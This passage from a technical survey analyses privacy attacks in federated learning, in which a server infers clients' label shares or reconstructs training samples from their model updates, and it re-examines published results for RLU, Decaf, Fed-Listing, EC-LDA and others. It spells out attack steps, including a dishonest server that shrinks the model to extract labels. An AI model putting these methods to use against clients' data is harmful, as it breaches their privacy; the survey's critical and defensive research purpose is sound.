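RLU places no conditions on the activation function or on repeated labels, but the server must know the batch size, the learning rate and the number of local steps. The paper's formulas count one batch per "local epoch", so ten epochs on CIFAR-10 with batches of 64 cover 640 labels. A client in NIID-Bench takes about 780 steps per round, so the RLU experiments are weak evidence of how well it works for local training that long.

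### Class-level and instance-level accuracy

Papers on label recovery report two scores. **Class-level accuracy** is the fraction of all classes for which the attack is right about whether the class is present. **Instance-level accuracy** is the fraction of individual labels that it recovers. If the attack estimates $\hat n_j$ samples of class $j$ and the true number is $n_j$, this is

$$\frac{\sum_j\min(\hat n_j,n_j)}{\sum_j n_j}$$

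When the estimated and true label counts have the same total, instance-level accuracy equals 1 minus half the Manhattan distance between the estimated and true shares, so a score of 0.95 means a distance of 0.1.

An attack can do much better on class-level accuracy than on instance-level accuracy, or the reverse. On CIFAR-10 with ten local epochs, RLU and iLRG had almost the same class-level accuracy, 0.845 and 0.843, but their instance-level accuracy was 0.946 and 0.717. iLRG identified which classes were present about as well as RLU did but was less accurate in estimating how many samples each one had. On CIFAR-100, iLRG recovered 90% of the labels with a class-level accuracy of 46%, because mistakes about classes with few samples hardly affect the instance-level score.

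### Results by level of skew

The next table gives instance-level accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, an untrained network and ten local epochs. LLG+ and ZLG+ are versions of the older attacks that use the same auxiliary data as RLU. The last column, which is not from the paper, estimates what a server would score by guessing that every client holds all labels in equal shares. It is 1 minus half the expected skew, rounded to the nearest 0.05.

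| Dirichlet parameter | LLG+ | ZLG+ | iLRG | RLU | Equal guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.941 | 0.944 | 0.820 | 0.931 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.905 | 0.897 | 0.766 | 0.943 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.882 | 0.867 | 0.715 | 0.944 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.831 | 0.812 | 0.630 | 0.947 | 0.30 |
| 0.05 | 0.766 | 0.747 | 0.449 | 0.961 | 0.20 |

The older attacks lose accuracy as skew grows, while RLU stays between 0.93 and 0.96. Skewed clients are still no safer from the older attacks. LLG+ beats a guess of equal label shares by about 0.1 at a parameter of 5 and by almost 0.6 at 0.05, because the guess loses accuracy much faster than LLG+ does. At a parameter of 5, iLRG is no better than guessing.

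Local training probably explains most of the difference between the attacks. With one local epoch and a parameter of 0.5, LLG+, ZLG+ and iLRG recovered about 98% of the labels, and RLU recovered all of them. With ten epochs, the three older attacks fell to between 72% and 88%. In the model with only biases, a client with equal shares starts with a zero gradient, so its probabilities never change and formulas for a single step remain correct. The single-class client's probability for its own class rises from 25% to 80% in four steps. Skewed clients therefore move furthest from the starting model that the older formulas assume, and RLU simulates that movement. The paper does not test this explanation separately.

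### Accurate models, FedProx and momentum

All the attacks become less accurate as the global model improves and the updates shrink. When the model reached 90% accuracy on its training data, RLU recovered 75.6% of the labels on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), 83.3% on CIFAR-10 and 72.6% on CIFAR-100. iLRG was 16 to 24 percentage points lower, and ZLG+ was 21 to 33 points lower. The paper attributes RLU's three figures to iLRG, but RLU would then exceed 100% on CIFAR-10, given the gap the paper reports.

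The local training method also matters because early steps count for more in the update under momentum and for less under FedProx. With a FedProx penalty of 5 and a learning rate of 0.01, the first of ten steps counts 0.63 times as much as the last. RLU's equations include these weights, which the server can calculate from settings it already knows, while the older attacks weight all steps equally. The table shows instance-level accuracy on CIFAR-10.

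| Local training | LLG+ | ZLG+ | iLRG | RLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedProx, penalty 0.5 | 0.747 | 0.795 | 0.691 | 0.938 |
| FedProx, penalty 5 | 0.665 | 0.682 | 0.616 | 0.899 |
| Momentum 0.1 | 0.884 | 0.872 | 0.919 | 0.935 |
| Momentum 0.9 | 0.883 | 0.871 | 0.450 | 0.928 |

Strong momentum halved iLRG's accuracy but left LLG+ and ZLG+ unchanged, so a wrong scale harms some attacks more than others. The older attacks were less predictable on SVHN. For example, when the FedProx penalty rose from 0.5 to 5, LLG+ fell from 0.917 to 0.079, far below the score from guessing equal shares for every class, while RLU stayed at 0.973.

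The paper also derives corrections for SCAFFOLD and two related methods, using past updates and control variates that the server already holds, but it reports results only for FedProx and momentum. It does not cover Adam.

### Removing absent classes before fitting the rest

The attack in *Decaf* avoids estimating probabilities. It compares the client's update with updates that the server produces itself from auxiliary data, in four stages:

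1. The server subtracts the global output layer from the client's and divides by the learning rate.
2. It removes every class whose weights show no positive change, as described earlier.
3. For each remaining class, it trains the global model on auxiliary samples of that class alone and records the change $g_c$ in the output layer. It also trains on a mixture of all remaining classes in equal amounts and records that change, $g_u$.
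4. It looks for non-negative factors $a_c$ and $a_u$ that make $\sum_c a_c g_c+a_u g_u$ as close as possible to the client's change. The estimated share of class $c$ is then $a_c+a_u$ divided by the sum of these values over all remaining classes.

The experiments used 100 auxiliary samples per class, but two per class gave similar results on Fashion-MNIST. A single round is enough to estimate a client's label shares. The error was lowest around the third round and rose slowly afterwards as the global model converged. Averaging the estimates from several early rounds reduced the error.

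The test federation had ten users, whose data ranged from an equal mix of classes to a single class. The table gives the Manhattan distance between the estimated and true label shares, calculated from the published results. The last column gives the error of a server that knows which classes a CIFAR-10 user holds and guesses that those classes have equal shares.

| User | Classes held | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Equal guess over held classes |
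|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, equal | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 2 | 10, uneven | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 10, uneven | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 10, uneven | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 9 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 8 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 7 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 5 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.68 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
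| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The attack found every absent class. For user 10, nine classes are absent, so the remaining one must have 100%, and the fit in the fourth stage adds nothing. For user 1, the attack does slightly worse than assuming equal shares. For the users in between, the fit reduces the error on CIFAR-10 by between a third and three quarters.

The estimated shares tend to be closer to equal than the true ones. User 9 holds three CIFAR-10 classes at 40%, 10% and 50%, and the attack estimated 37%, 25% and 38%. The cause may be the formula in the fourth stage, which adds the same factor $a_u$ to every class. Tests without the mixed reference $g_u$ also support this explanation. In those tests on MNIST, the error for the equal user rose to 0.59, but the error for user 9 was only 0.03.

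Skipping the second stage on MNIST raised the errors of users 5 to 10 to between 0.42 and 0.76, and the estimated share of the single-class user's class was 63% instead of 100%. The second stage should make no difference to users 1 to 4, who hold every class, yet the errors for users 3 and 4 were about 0.15 higher in this test than in the main one. Small differences in the table are therefore unreliable, because results vary that much between runs.

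On larger networks, the final estimates no longer distinguished rare classes from absent ones. With the image networks ResNet18 and VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the attack estimated a share of zero for several classes that made up 1% to 4% of a user's data. The published results do not show whether the second stage or the fit produced those zeros.

### What the proof covers

*Decaf* supports its test with a proof that no weight for an absent class increases if the features are never negative. The proof covers one training sample, but the result extends to any batch without samples of the class, because zero or negative changes cannot add up to a positive one.

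The attack relies on the converse, that a class is absent if none of its weights rise. This is true for one sample, but the proof does not extend it to mixed batches. The earlier dominant-class client whose samples all had the same features is a counterexample for mixed batches.

The output-layer formula gives the condition under which the test works. Let $\bar h_{j,l}$ be the average of feature $l$ over the client's samples of class $j$, and $\bar h_{\text{other},l}$ its average over all the other samples. In an untrained model with $C$ classes, weight $l$ of class $j$ rises in the first step only if

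$$\frac{\bar h_{j,l}}{\bar h_{\text{other},l}}>\frac{1-s_j}{(C-1)\,s_j}$$

With ten classes and a share of 10%, any feature that is stronger in class $j$ than elsewhere is enough. With a share of 1%, some feature must be 11 times as strong in class $j$ as elsewhere. Training lowers this threshold. If the model gives class $j$ a probability of 70% on its own samples and 1% on others, a feature 3.3 times as strong is enough at the same 1% share.

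The output layers in the experiments took between 128 and 1,024 features as input, so each class probably had at least one feature that responded mostly to it. This may be why the test worked so well in practice. The test is least reliable for a rare class that resembles the client's common ones, such as an uncommon tumour that looks like a common one.

Leaky ReLU, an activation function that lets small negative values through, can also produce small positive changes for absent classes. *Decaf* suggests raising the threshold for these networks, for example from 0 to 0.001. A higher threshold makes the test more likely to miss a rare class.

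### Predictions on public data

In federated distillation, clients exchange predictions on a shared public dataset instead of model parameters, as in FedCC. The server never receives an output layer, but the label shares still affect the predictions it receives.

Shi, Ouyang and Wang (2025), in *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation*, use a model's tendency to over-predict the classes it has seen most often. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with too many cats and trucks, then showed it 500 horse images. Its average probabilities were 0.57 for horse, 0.22 for cat and 0.07 for truck, so most of the probability it gave to wrong classes went to the two over-represented ones.

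Their attack averages a client's predicted probabilities over a public set $P$ that contains every class equally often:

$$\hat s_j=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P}p_j(x)$$

A model that classified every public image correctly and with certainty would give $1/C$ for every class and leak nothing this way. The leak comes from the model's errors, which are common when labels are skewed. With ten clients and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, the clients' CIFAR-10 models averaged 23% accuracy before the clients shared anything.

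Shi and colleagues report the average error per class, and ten times that value is the Manhattan distance. For the distillation method DS-FL on CIFAR-10, the attack's distances are roughly 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3 at Dirichlet parameters of 10, 1 and 0.1, compared with about 0.5, 0.8 and 1.5 for random guesses. Shi and colleagues conclude that the attack works better on more uniform clients. This is true of the raw error, but the attack improves on random guessing most for skewed clients.

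Unlike attacks on updates, this attack did not weaken in later rounds. Each client trains on its private data again before it sends predictions, which renews the bias towards its own classes. More local training and a larger public set both increased the leak. The attack also worked when the public images came from CIFAR-100, whose classes differ from those of CIFAR-10. In FedMD, another distillation method, clients first train on the labelled public data, which reduced the leak when the public and private data were similar.

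The server in these experiments follows the protocol but chooses which public samples the clients label. To balance the classes, it needs to know roughly what the public images show.

### Guidance matrices

Methods that improve training on clients with skewed labels can give the server another way to infer those clients' label shares. In FedLEx, each client first trains the model on its own data and sends the server the squared change in every parameter, called a guidance matrix. The server averages the matrices, and clients use the result to scale their later updates.

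Squaring the bias changes removes their signs, so a server can no longer tell absent classes from present ones by sign, but it can still compare sizes. After one plain gradient step from an untrained four-class model, a single-class client's biases change by 0.75η for its own class and 0.25η for each of the others. The squared change is therefore nine times as large for its own class as for any other.

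In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Loss Exploration for Vision-Based Perception under Non-IID Data*, Yuca, Internò and colleagues (2026) tested this leak on traffic signs, because the mix of signs in a vehicle's data can reveal where it drives. They simulated 120 clients, each with 300 images from one to four classes. They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to predict a client's most common sign from its guidance matrix. It was right for 50% to 84% of clients, depending on the setting, compared with about 2% for random guesses among 43 or 62 classes.

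Accuracy was highest when clients held few classes, but it did not rise steadily with skew. The attack did best at a Dirichlet parameter of 0.2 and worse at both 0.1 and 0.3. A smaller parameter should make the most common class stand out more, so the peak at 0.2 is surprising, and Yuca and colleagues do not explain it. With 120 clients, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about four points, so chance could account for small differences between the three settings.

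The paper's abstract describes the attack as inferring clients' label sets, but the experiment predicts only the most common class. The random forest also learned from the matrices of other clients whose most common class was known. A real server would have to produce such examples itself by training the model on auxiliary images with different label mixes.

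## Attacks trained on simulated splits

A server can also train a model to predict the share of each label in a client's data from the client's update. To get training examples, it simulates clients with label shares it has chosen and records their updates. The model learns the effects of many local steps or an unusual optimizer from these examples, so the server needs no formula for them. Its estimates are reliable only for clients that resemble the simulated ones, so the attack depends heavily on which splits the server simulates.

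### Simulated clients as training examples

Rajani, Dematties and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Predictions of Data Distributions Across Federated Internet-of-Things Devices*, describe a simple version of the method:

1. The attacker takes the global model that the server sends to the clients.
2. It gives each simulated client a random subset of auxiliary data with known label shares.
3. It trains a copy of the global model on each subset, with the same learning rate and number of passes as the real clients.
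4. It pairs each trained model with the label shares behind it and trains a neural network on these pairs.
5. It applies the network to the model that a real client returns.

A trained model has too many parameters to feed into a small network, so Rajani and colleagues compressed each model to ten numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the simulated models differ most. They trained the network on 10,000 simulated clients and tested it on 2,000 others whose images came from a separate part of the same dataset. They report near-perfect predictions on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

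Ten numbers are enough because models trained on similar labels end up close together. In another experiment, Rajani and colleagues trained 100 clients, each with one class making up 80% of its data. Two numbers per model were enough to group the clients by their main class. Clients with similar main classes, such as cats and dogs, were close to each other in the early layers, but the arrangement of the groups looked arbitrary in the final layer. Groups formed even when the network learned only to reproduce images of digits, without labels. The leak therefore comes partly from the images, and hiding the output layer would not remove all of it.

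The prediction test covered only the first round, when the global model is untrained and its errors are large. Updates shrink as the model improves, so a first-round result is weak evidence about round 50.

### Finding a client's most common class

Zhou and colleagues designed their Preference Profiling Attack for the simpler task of inferring which class is the most or least common in a client's data. The server briefly trains the client's returned model on a few auxiliary samples of one class. The sum of the absolute changes in all the parameters, divided by the learning rate, is the model's sensitivity to that class. The sensitivity is small if the client held many samples of the class, because the model already gives such samples a high probability and their gradients are small. The server repeats this for every class and passes the sensitivities to a classifier that it trained on simulated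 clients with known preferences.

Averaging weakens the signal because the global model mixes the traces of all clients. Zhou and colleagues counter this in two ways. Their classifier uses the difference in sensitivity between the model the client received and the model it returned. The server also averages the victim's model only with those of clients that hold little of the victim's most common class, and sends the result to the victim alone. The victim then starts from a model that is weak on that class, so local training changes the sensitivity more.

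In the main experiments, ten clients held 4,000 samples each and the server had 150 auxiliary samples per class. The attack correctly identified the most common class for 89% of MNIST clients and 97% of CIFAR-10 clients, compared with 10% for random guessing. Accuracy was above 90% whenever the most common class made up more than 40% of a client's data. It fell as the shares of the two most common classes became closer, and a client with equal shares has no single most common class. The attack was 78% accurate on product photographs and 88% accurate on photographs of facial expressions.

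The custom averaging lowered the global model's accuracy from 91.3% to 90.2% on MNIST and from 82.1% to 81.3% on CIFAR-10. Clients would find drops this small hard to notice.

*LPIA* (Bai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) adapts the attack to graph neural networks, which classify linked nodes by combining each node's features with those of its neighbours. These links change how gradients respond to labels, so the adapted attack calculates sensitivity differently and uses a different rule for choosing which models to average. The paper reports strong results on three types of network and four graph datasets.

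### Accuracy per class over many rounds

Ma and colleagues estimate a client's full label mix from its model's accuracy on each class. As the earlier experiments on forgetting showed, a client's model gets worse at classes that the client lacks. The server can measure this by testing every returned model on auxiliary data. In each round, it also trains simulated clients from the same global model and records their accuracy on each class. A recurrent neural network, which reads data in sequence, then learns to predict the label mix from the accuracies by class and round. The simulated clients never enter the average, so real clients receive nothing unusual.

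The simulated clients should have about as much data as the victim, since more data means more local steps. If the victim's dataset size is unknown, the server trains a simulated client and doubles or halves its data until its gradient is roughly the same size as the victim's. But label skew also affects the size of the gradient. In the earlier four-class example, the gradient of the biases is zero for an equal client and largest for a single-class client, even if both have the same number of samples. The server could therefore mistake a skewed client for a larger one. This problem would hardly show up in the experiments, because every client had between 3,000 and 5,000 samples.

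Ma and colleagues trained the attack on 900 simulated clients and tested it on 300 others. The table gives the Manhattan distance between the estimated and true label shares for clients whose mixes were drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. The equal-guess column gives the expected error from assuming that all labels have equal shares, calculated from the Dirichlet parameter α.

| Dataset | Classes | α | Equal guess | *Decaf* | Ma and colleagues |
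|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.092 | 0.081 |
| MNIST | 10 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.091 | 0.068 |
| MNIST | 10 | 2 | 0.51 | 0.103 | 0.071 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.085 | 0.063 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.085 | 0.069 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 2 | 0.51 | 0.093 | 0.061 |
| FER2013 (facial expressions) | 7 | 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.414 | 0.097 |
| FER2013 (facial expressions) | 7 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.286 | 0.080 |
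| FER2013 (facial expressions) | 7 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.088 |
| AG News (news articles) | 4 | 0.1 | 1.25 | 0.152 | 0.060 |
| AG News (news articles) | 4 | 0.4 | 0.89 | 0.329 | 0.108 |
| AG News (news articles) | 4 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.349 | 0.107 |

The attack's error stays between 0.06 and 0.11 at every level of skew, while the error from guessing equal shares rises to more than 1. The attack has a small advantage over *Decaf* on the two simpler image datasets and a large one on the other two. Ma and colleagues also turned the Preference Profiling Attack into an estimate of all the shares by rescaling its class probabilities. This estimate had a higher error than guessing equal shares in ten of the twelve cases. The exceptions were the two most skewed AG News settings, where a client often holds mostly one class, so an attack that only looks for the main class does well.

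For i.i.d. clients, Ma and colleagues let each class's count vary by up to 10% around an equal share, because inferring the labels of perfectly balanced clients would be meaningless. The attack's errors were 0.044 on MNIST, 0.044 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.063 on AG News. Guessing an equal share for every class would give an error of about 0.05 or slightly less if the counts vary uniformly within that range. These results therefore show no leak, although Ma and colleagues present them as evidence that the attack works. *Decaf* had a lower error than their attack on MNIST and AG News in this test.

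Ma and colleagues also tested clients that each held three classes, or two for AG News. In their plots of individual clients, the estimated class shares are close to the true ones. They did not test single-class clients.

### Why the same splits recur as tests

For a dataset with three classes, every possible label mix is a point in a triangle. A client with equal amounts of each class is at the centre, and the three single-class clients are at the corners. A client that lacks one class and has equal amounts of the other two is at the middle of a side, and a dominant-class client is between the centre and a corner. A client with random proportions can be anywhere. An attack can fail in different ways in different parts of the triangle.

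On an **equal split**, an attack that always guesses equal label shares has zero error, so a low error is not evidence of a leak. The split is useful for testing whether an attack predicts skew that does not exist.

A random split tests the whole range of label mixes, but its average result can hide failures at the extremes. That average also depends heavily on the Dirichlet parameter. Rajani and colleagues used equal numbers of clients at parameters of 0.1, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. With ten classes, the expected distances from an equal mix are 1.42, 0.70, 0.24, 0.08 and 0.02, so three fifths of their clients have nearly equal mixes.

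In a missing-class split, the true proportion of each absent class is exactly zero. Many attack models end in a softmax, which can output values close to zero but never zero itself. If the attack assigns 5% to an absent class, its estimates for the other classes are 5 percentage points too low in total, which gives an L1 distance of 0.10.

When a client holds only one class, the attack's error is $2(1-\hat s)$, where $\hat s$ is the share the attack gives to that class. An attack that identifies the class but gives it only 70% still has an error of 0.6. An attack trained to keep its average error low tends to give such cautious estimates when it is unsure.

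The training clients must cover these cases too. In the earlier four-class example, one step of the Adam optimizer produces the same bias changes for a client with only class A and for one with 5/8 class A and 1/8 each of the other three classes. If the attack sees only those changes and has trained only on single-class clients, it will predict 100% A for both, which gives an error of 0.75 on the dominant-class client. If it has trained only on dominant-class clients, it makes the same size of error on the single-class client.

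### Fed-Listing

Fed-Listing, the attack by Nakarmi and colleagues, uses the usual splits for both training and testing. It targets a federation that trains a graph neural network. The honest-but-curious server needs auxiliary nodes with the same classes as the clients' nodes.

The server divides the auxiliary data into subsets with similar class shares. It splits each subset among simulated clients in four ways: equal shares, random shares, a single class per client, and some classes missing from some clients. It then simulates a complete federated training run on each split. For every simulated client, it records the change in the output layer in each round and joins these records into one list. A small neural network with two hidden layers learns to predict the client's label shares from this list.

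Nakarmi and colleagues tested the attack on three citation networks (Cora, PubMed and Citeseer) and on the product network Amazon Computers. They set aside 20% of each dataset as auxiliary data and gave the rest to ten clients, which trained for 50 rounds with Adam. The tests used all four splits from the attack's training and a fifth that it had not trained on, in which one class dominates each client's data.

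Attack results on random splits improved as the server simulated more federations. Results on single-class and missing-class clients each improved when that type made up a larger share of the simulated clients. A real server does not know its victim's type, so raising the share of one type risks larger errors on the others.

### Fed-Listing against an equal guess

The table gives Manhattan distances for the splits where the error of an equal guess is known. The two Fed-Listing columns come from the same paper, one from its main experiment and the other from a later comparison of output-layer updates with updates from all layers. Both appear to use the same settings, with the same type of network and an attack that uses only the output layer.

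| Test split | Dataset | Equal guess | Fed-Listing, main | Fed-Listing, later | Random guess | *Decaf* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Cora | 0 | 0.221 | 0.198 | 0.399 | 0.422 |
| Equal | PubMed | 0 | 0.166 | 0.333 | 0.315 | 0.336 |
| Equal | Citeseer | 0 | 0.152 | 0.225 | 0.334 | 0.147 |
| Equal | Amazon | 0 | 0.435 | 0.796 | 0.489 | 0.706 |
| One class missing | Cora | 0.286 | 0.183 | 0.543 | 0.471 | 0.635 |
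| One class missing | PubMed | 0.667 | 0.243 | 0.834 | 0.382 | 0.353 |
| One class missing | Citeseer | 0.333 | 0.412 | 0.552 | 0.625 | 0.692 |
| One class missing | Amazon | 0.200 | 0.617 | 0.120 | 0.805 | 0.665 |
| Single class | Cora | 1.714 | 1.287 | 1.679 | 1.787 | 1.350 |
| Single class | PubMed | 1.333 | 1.196 | 0.842 | 0.940 | 1.000 |
| Single class | Citeseer | 1.667 | 1.676 | 1.547 | 1.615 | 1.292 |
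| Single class | Amazon | 1.800 | 0.860 | 1.731 | 1.732 | 1.874 |

The equal-guess errors for the first two splits assume that an equal client has the same number of samples of every class, and that a missing-class client has the same number of samples of each class it holds. If "equal" clients instead have the same class proportions as an unbalanced dataset, the equal guess has an error above zero. The single-class figures don't depend on this assumption, because the error of an equal guess is the same whichever class the client holds.

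On equal clients, Fed-Listing is always worse than guessing equal shares for every class, because its network predicts skew that the clients do not have. On single-class clients, the main experiment shows that it beats an equal guess on Amazon, Cora and PubMed, but not on Citeseer. The attack gave the client's only class a share of 57% on Amazon (an equal guess would give 10%), 36% on Cora (14%), 40% on PubMed (33%) and 16% on Citeseer (17%).

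The gains mostly disappear or move to other datasets in the later experiment. The error on Amazon rises from 0.860 to 1.731, close to the 1.8 of an equal guess, while the error on PubMed falls from 1.196 to 0.842. None of the four datasets shows a gain of more than 0.15 over the equal guess in both experiments. The results for missing classes change as much, with Fed-Listing beating the equal guess on Cora and PubMed in the main experiment but only on Amazon in the later one.

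Chance seems to play a large role in these results, judging by the errors of the random guesses. If the normal distribution behind the guesses treats every class alike, they average out to equal shares, and over many draws their error cannot be lower than that of the equal guess. Yet on PubMed, the random guesses have a reported error of 0.940 for single-class clients, against 1.333 for the equal guess, and 0.382 for missing-class clients, against 0.667. The results may therefore come from only a few test clients. The missing-class error could also be this low because only some of the tested clients lacked a class, in which case the equal guess would also have a lower error than the table shows.

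The random split gives the best evidence for the attack. Fed-Listing's errors on it were 0.183 on Cora, 0.093 on PubMed, 0.107 on Citeseer and 0.225 on Amazon, and the later experiment gave similar or lower errors except on PubMed, where the error was 0.254. Random guesses had errors between 0.336 and 1.050. The Amazon result is the most convincing because random guesses had an error of 1.050 there, compared with 0.489 on equal clients, which indicates that the random clients were strongly skewed. On Citeseer, random guesses had nearly the same error on the random split (0.336) as on the equal split (0.334), so the random clients may have been close to balanced.

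### Contradictions in the Fed-Listing results

Nakarmi and colleagues write in their analysis that label shares are easier to infer on equal and random splits than on single-class and dominant-class splits. In their conclusion, they instead stress that Fed-Listing beats the baselines particularly on single-class and dominant-class clients. The main experiment supports the analysis. Fed-Listing had a lower Manhattan distance than both random guesses and *Decaf* in 11 of the 12 tests on equal, random and missing-class clients, but in only four of the eight tests on single-class and dominant-class clients.

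Two rows for Cora also appear to contain a copying error. Fed-Listing with real auxiliary data has the same results to three decimal places on the random and missing-class splits (a Manhattan distance of 0.183, a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.002 and a cosine similarity of 0.971). The random-guess results are also identical in the two rows, but those of the other attacks differ. In the later experiment, the Manhattan distance is similar for the random split (0.184) but 0.543 for the missing-class split, so the low missing-class figure for Cora is probably wrong.

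The Jensen–Shannon column is also unreliable. On single-class Cora clients, the paper reports a divergence of 0.035 with a Manhattan distance of 1.287. For two label mixes with Manhattan distance $D$, the divergence in natural logarithms is at least $D^2/8$, which is about 0.21 here. For random guesses on single-class PubMed clients, the paper reports a divergence of 0.620 with a distance of 0.940, but the divergence at that distance can be at most 0.47, even with base-2 logarithms. The first value is too low and the second too high, so no single change of scale, such as dividing by the number of classes, explains both. The Manhattan distances are therefore the better guide.

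### Limits of the training examples

The size of the simulated clients may explain part of Fed-Listing's weakness. Cora has 2,708 papers, so the auxiliary set has about 540. If the server splits all of these among ten simulated clients in one federation, each gets about 54, while a real client has about 217. With batches of 32, a real client takes seven steps per pass and a simulated one takes two, so their updates differ in size even with the same label mix. Ma and colleagues estimate the victim's dataset size to avoid this problem. Nakarmi and colleagues let the server reuse samples, which could make simulated clients larger but gives them less varied data.

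The attack's error also depends on which layers it uses. Nakarmi and colleagues use only the output layer because this makes training the attack up to 479 times faster and works better in most of their tests. But on single-class clients, using all layers reduced the error from 1.679 to 0.994 on Cora and from 1.547 to 0.886 on Citeseer. The earlier layers of a graph network combine features from neighbouring nodes, and nodes of the same class are often linked, so these layers may reveal which class a client holds. On equal clients, though, using all layers raised the error on Cora from 0.198 to 0.779.

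The server may also lack suitable auxiliary data. When Nakarmi and colleagues replaced the real auxiliary nodes with a synthetic graph, Fed-Listing's error on equal clients rose to between 0.27 and 0.62. On Cora, Citeseer and Amazon, this error was higher than that of random guessing. On single-class clients, the synthetic graph gave slightly lower errors than real data on Cora and Citeseer, which again suggests that the single-class results are mostly noise.

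### EC-LDA, an attack that alters the model

Cheng, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *EC-LDA*, get far more accurate label shares from graph networks, but their server changes the model it sends to clients. The attack uses the weights of the output layer. Let $I_i$ be the sum of all features of sample $i$ that enter this layer. If the client takes one step on $n$ samples, the gradients in the weight row of class $j$ add up to

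$$G_j=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(p_{ij}-[y_i=j]\right)I_i$$

If every sample had the same sum $\bar I$, the class share would be

$$s_j=\bar p_j-\frac{G_j}{\bar I}$$

This is the earlier bias formula with the weights in place of the bias. In practice the sums differ between samples, which causes errors. Cheng and colleagues found that each additional graph layer increases the differences.

In one round of the attack, the server saves the global model and scales all parameters down until their overall length, the square root of the sum of their squares, is at most 0.01. It sends the scaled model to the clients, infers the label shares from their updates, discards the resulting average and continues training from the saved model. The attack uses up one round of training. It needs no real auxiliary data because the server estimates $\bar p_j$ and $\bar I$ by running random numbers close to zero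 through the model.

Shrinking also makes the unknown probabilities predictable. Tiny output weights give all classes nearly the same score, so every $p_{ij}$ is close to $1/C$, as in the first step of an untrained model. If the graph layers have bias terms, the features also become more alike. With two or more layers, the part of a feature that depends on the input passes through several tiny weight matrices, while the last bias is scaled down only once, so the bias, which is the same for every node, dominates. This would also explain why Cheng and colleagues got better results with more layers.

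EC-LDA was tested on six graphs with 4 to 70 classes. Each client held a group of densely linked nodes, so its label mix depended on the graph's structure. With five local passes, the cosine similarity between estimated and true label shares was at least 0.999. iLRG, a formula-based attack, reached between 0.25 and 0.68. When Nakarmi and colleagues ran EC-LDA on their five splits, the Manhattan distance between estimated and true shares was at most 0.089, and it was 0.000 for single-class clients on Cora and PubMed.

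Cheng and colleagues also report perfect results for link prediction, where the model decides whether two nodes are connected. But they gave every client equal numbers of connected and unconnected pairs, so a server could get the same results without the attack by guessing 50% each.

Clients can easily detect the attack by checking the model, because its parameters are suddenly almost zero and it performs no better than chance on their own data. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that clients may notice. Nakarmi and colleagues treat EC-LDA as a practical upper limit for their passive attack, but the two attacks use different updates. EC-LDA shows what a dishonest server could learn from a client that doesn't check the model. An honest-but-curious server has similar conditions only in the first round, when the model is still untrained.

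### Why Decaf does well in one paper and badly in another

*Decaf* made no error on single-class clients in any of the five datasets in its own paper. In the Fed-Listing experiments, its error on such clients ranged from 1.000 to 1.874. Errors this large mean its test for absent classes kept absent classes or removed the one that was present.

The test requires that no feature entering the output layer is negative. A graph layer averages or adds the features of neighbouring nodes, so the results are non-negative if the network applied ReLU to those features, but can be negative if it used Tanh. Weight decay can also raise the weights of absent classes. Nakarmi and colleagues write that they adapted *Decaf*'s code for graphs, and this may also have introduced errors.

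Other differences affect clients with several classes. *Decaf* compares the client's update with reference updates from auxiliary samples of one class at a time. On a graph, auxiliary nodes from one class lack their usual links to other classes, so their features differ from those of the same class in the client's graph. Links between classes also make the classes' features more alike, which makes the reference updates harder to tell apart. *Decaf*'s error is lowest around the third round and rises as the model learns, but the graph experiments ran for 50 rounds.

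In the comparison by Ma and colleagues, *Decaf*'s error was below 0.05 on all three datasets with i.i.d. clients. With Dirichlet clients, it ranged from 0.085 on Fashion-MNIST to 0.414 on facial expressions. In the original *Decaf* paper, errors on the same facial expression dataset ranged from 0 to 0.28 with a small network, depending on the client, but reached 0.40 with ResNet18 and 0.46 with VGG16.

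## Recovering samples and tracing them to clients

Label shares describe a client's data as a whole. The server's operator may also want to recover individual records, or to trace a record they already have to the client it came from. The label split affects both recovery and tracing, because it determines which labels occur together in a batch and how many clients share a class.

### Matching a dummy gradient to the real one

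Gradient inversion reconstructs training samples from a gradient. The attacker knows the model the client started from and the gradient $g$ that the client computed, and searches for inputs that would have produced the same gradient:

1. It fills dummy images with random pixels and gives them labels.
2. It computes the gradient of the loss on these images, using a copy of the model.
3. It measures the distance between this gradient and $g$.
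4. It changes the pixels, while the model stays fixed, so that the distance shrinks, and returns to step 2.

Written as one problem, the search is

$$\min_{x}\; d\!\left(\nabla_\theta\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i),\;g\right)+\lambda R(x)$$

where $B$ is the number of images, $d$ is a distance and $R$ penalises unlikely images, such as ones with a lot of noise between neighbouring pixels. In *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy*, Zhu and colleagues ran between 300 and 25,000 iterations, depending on the attack.

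The attacker also doesn't know the labels $y_i$ at first. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) note in *SoK*, a survey and test of gradient inversion, that most attacks take the labels as known or infer them beforehand. This helps because, for a single sample, no dummy image can match the real gradient exactly if the label is wrong. By the output-layer formulas, a wrong label gives two of the bias gradients the wrong sign whatever the image's pixels are.

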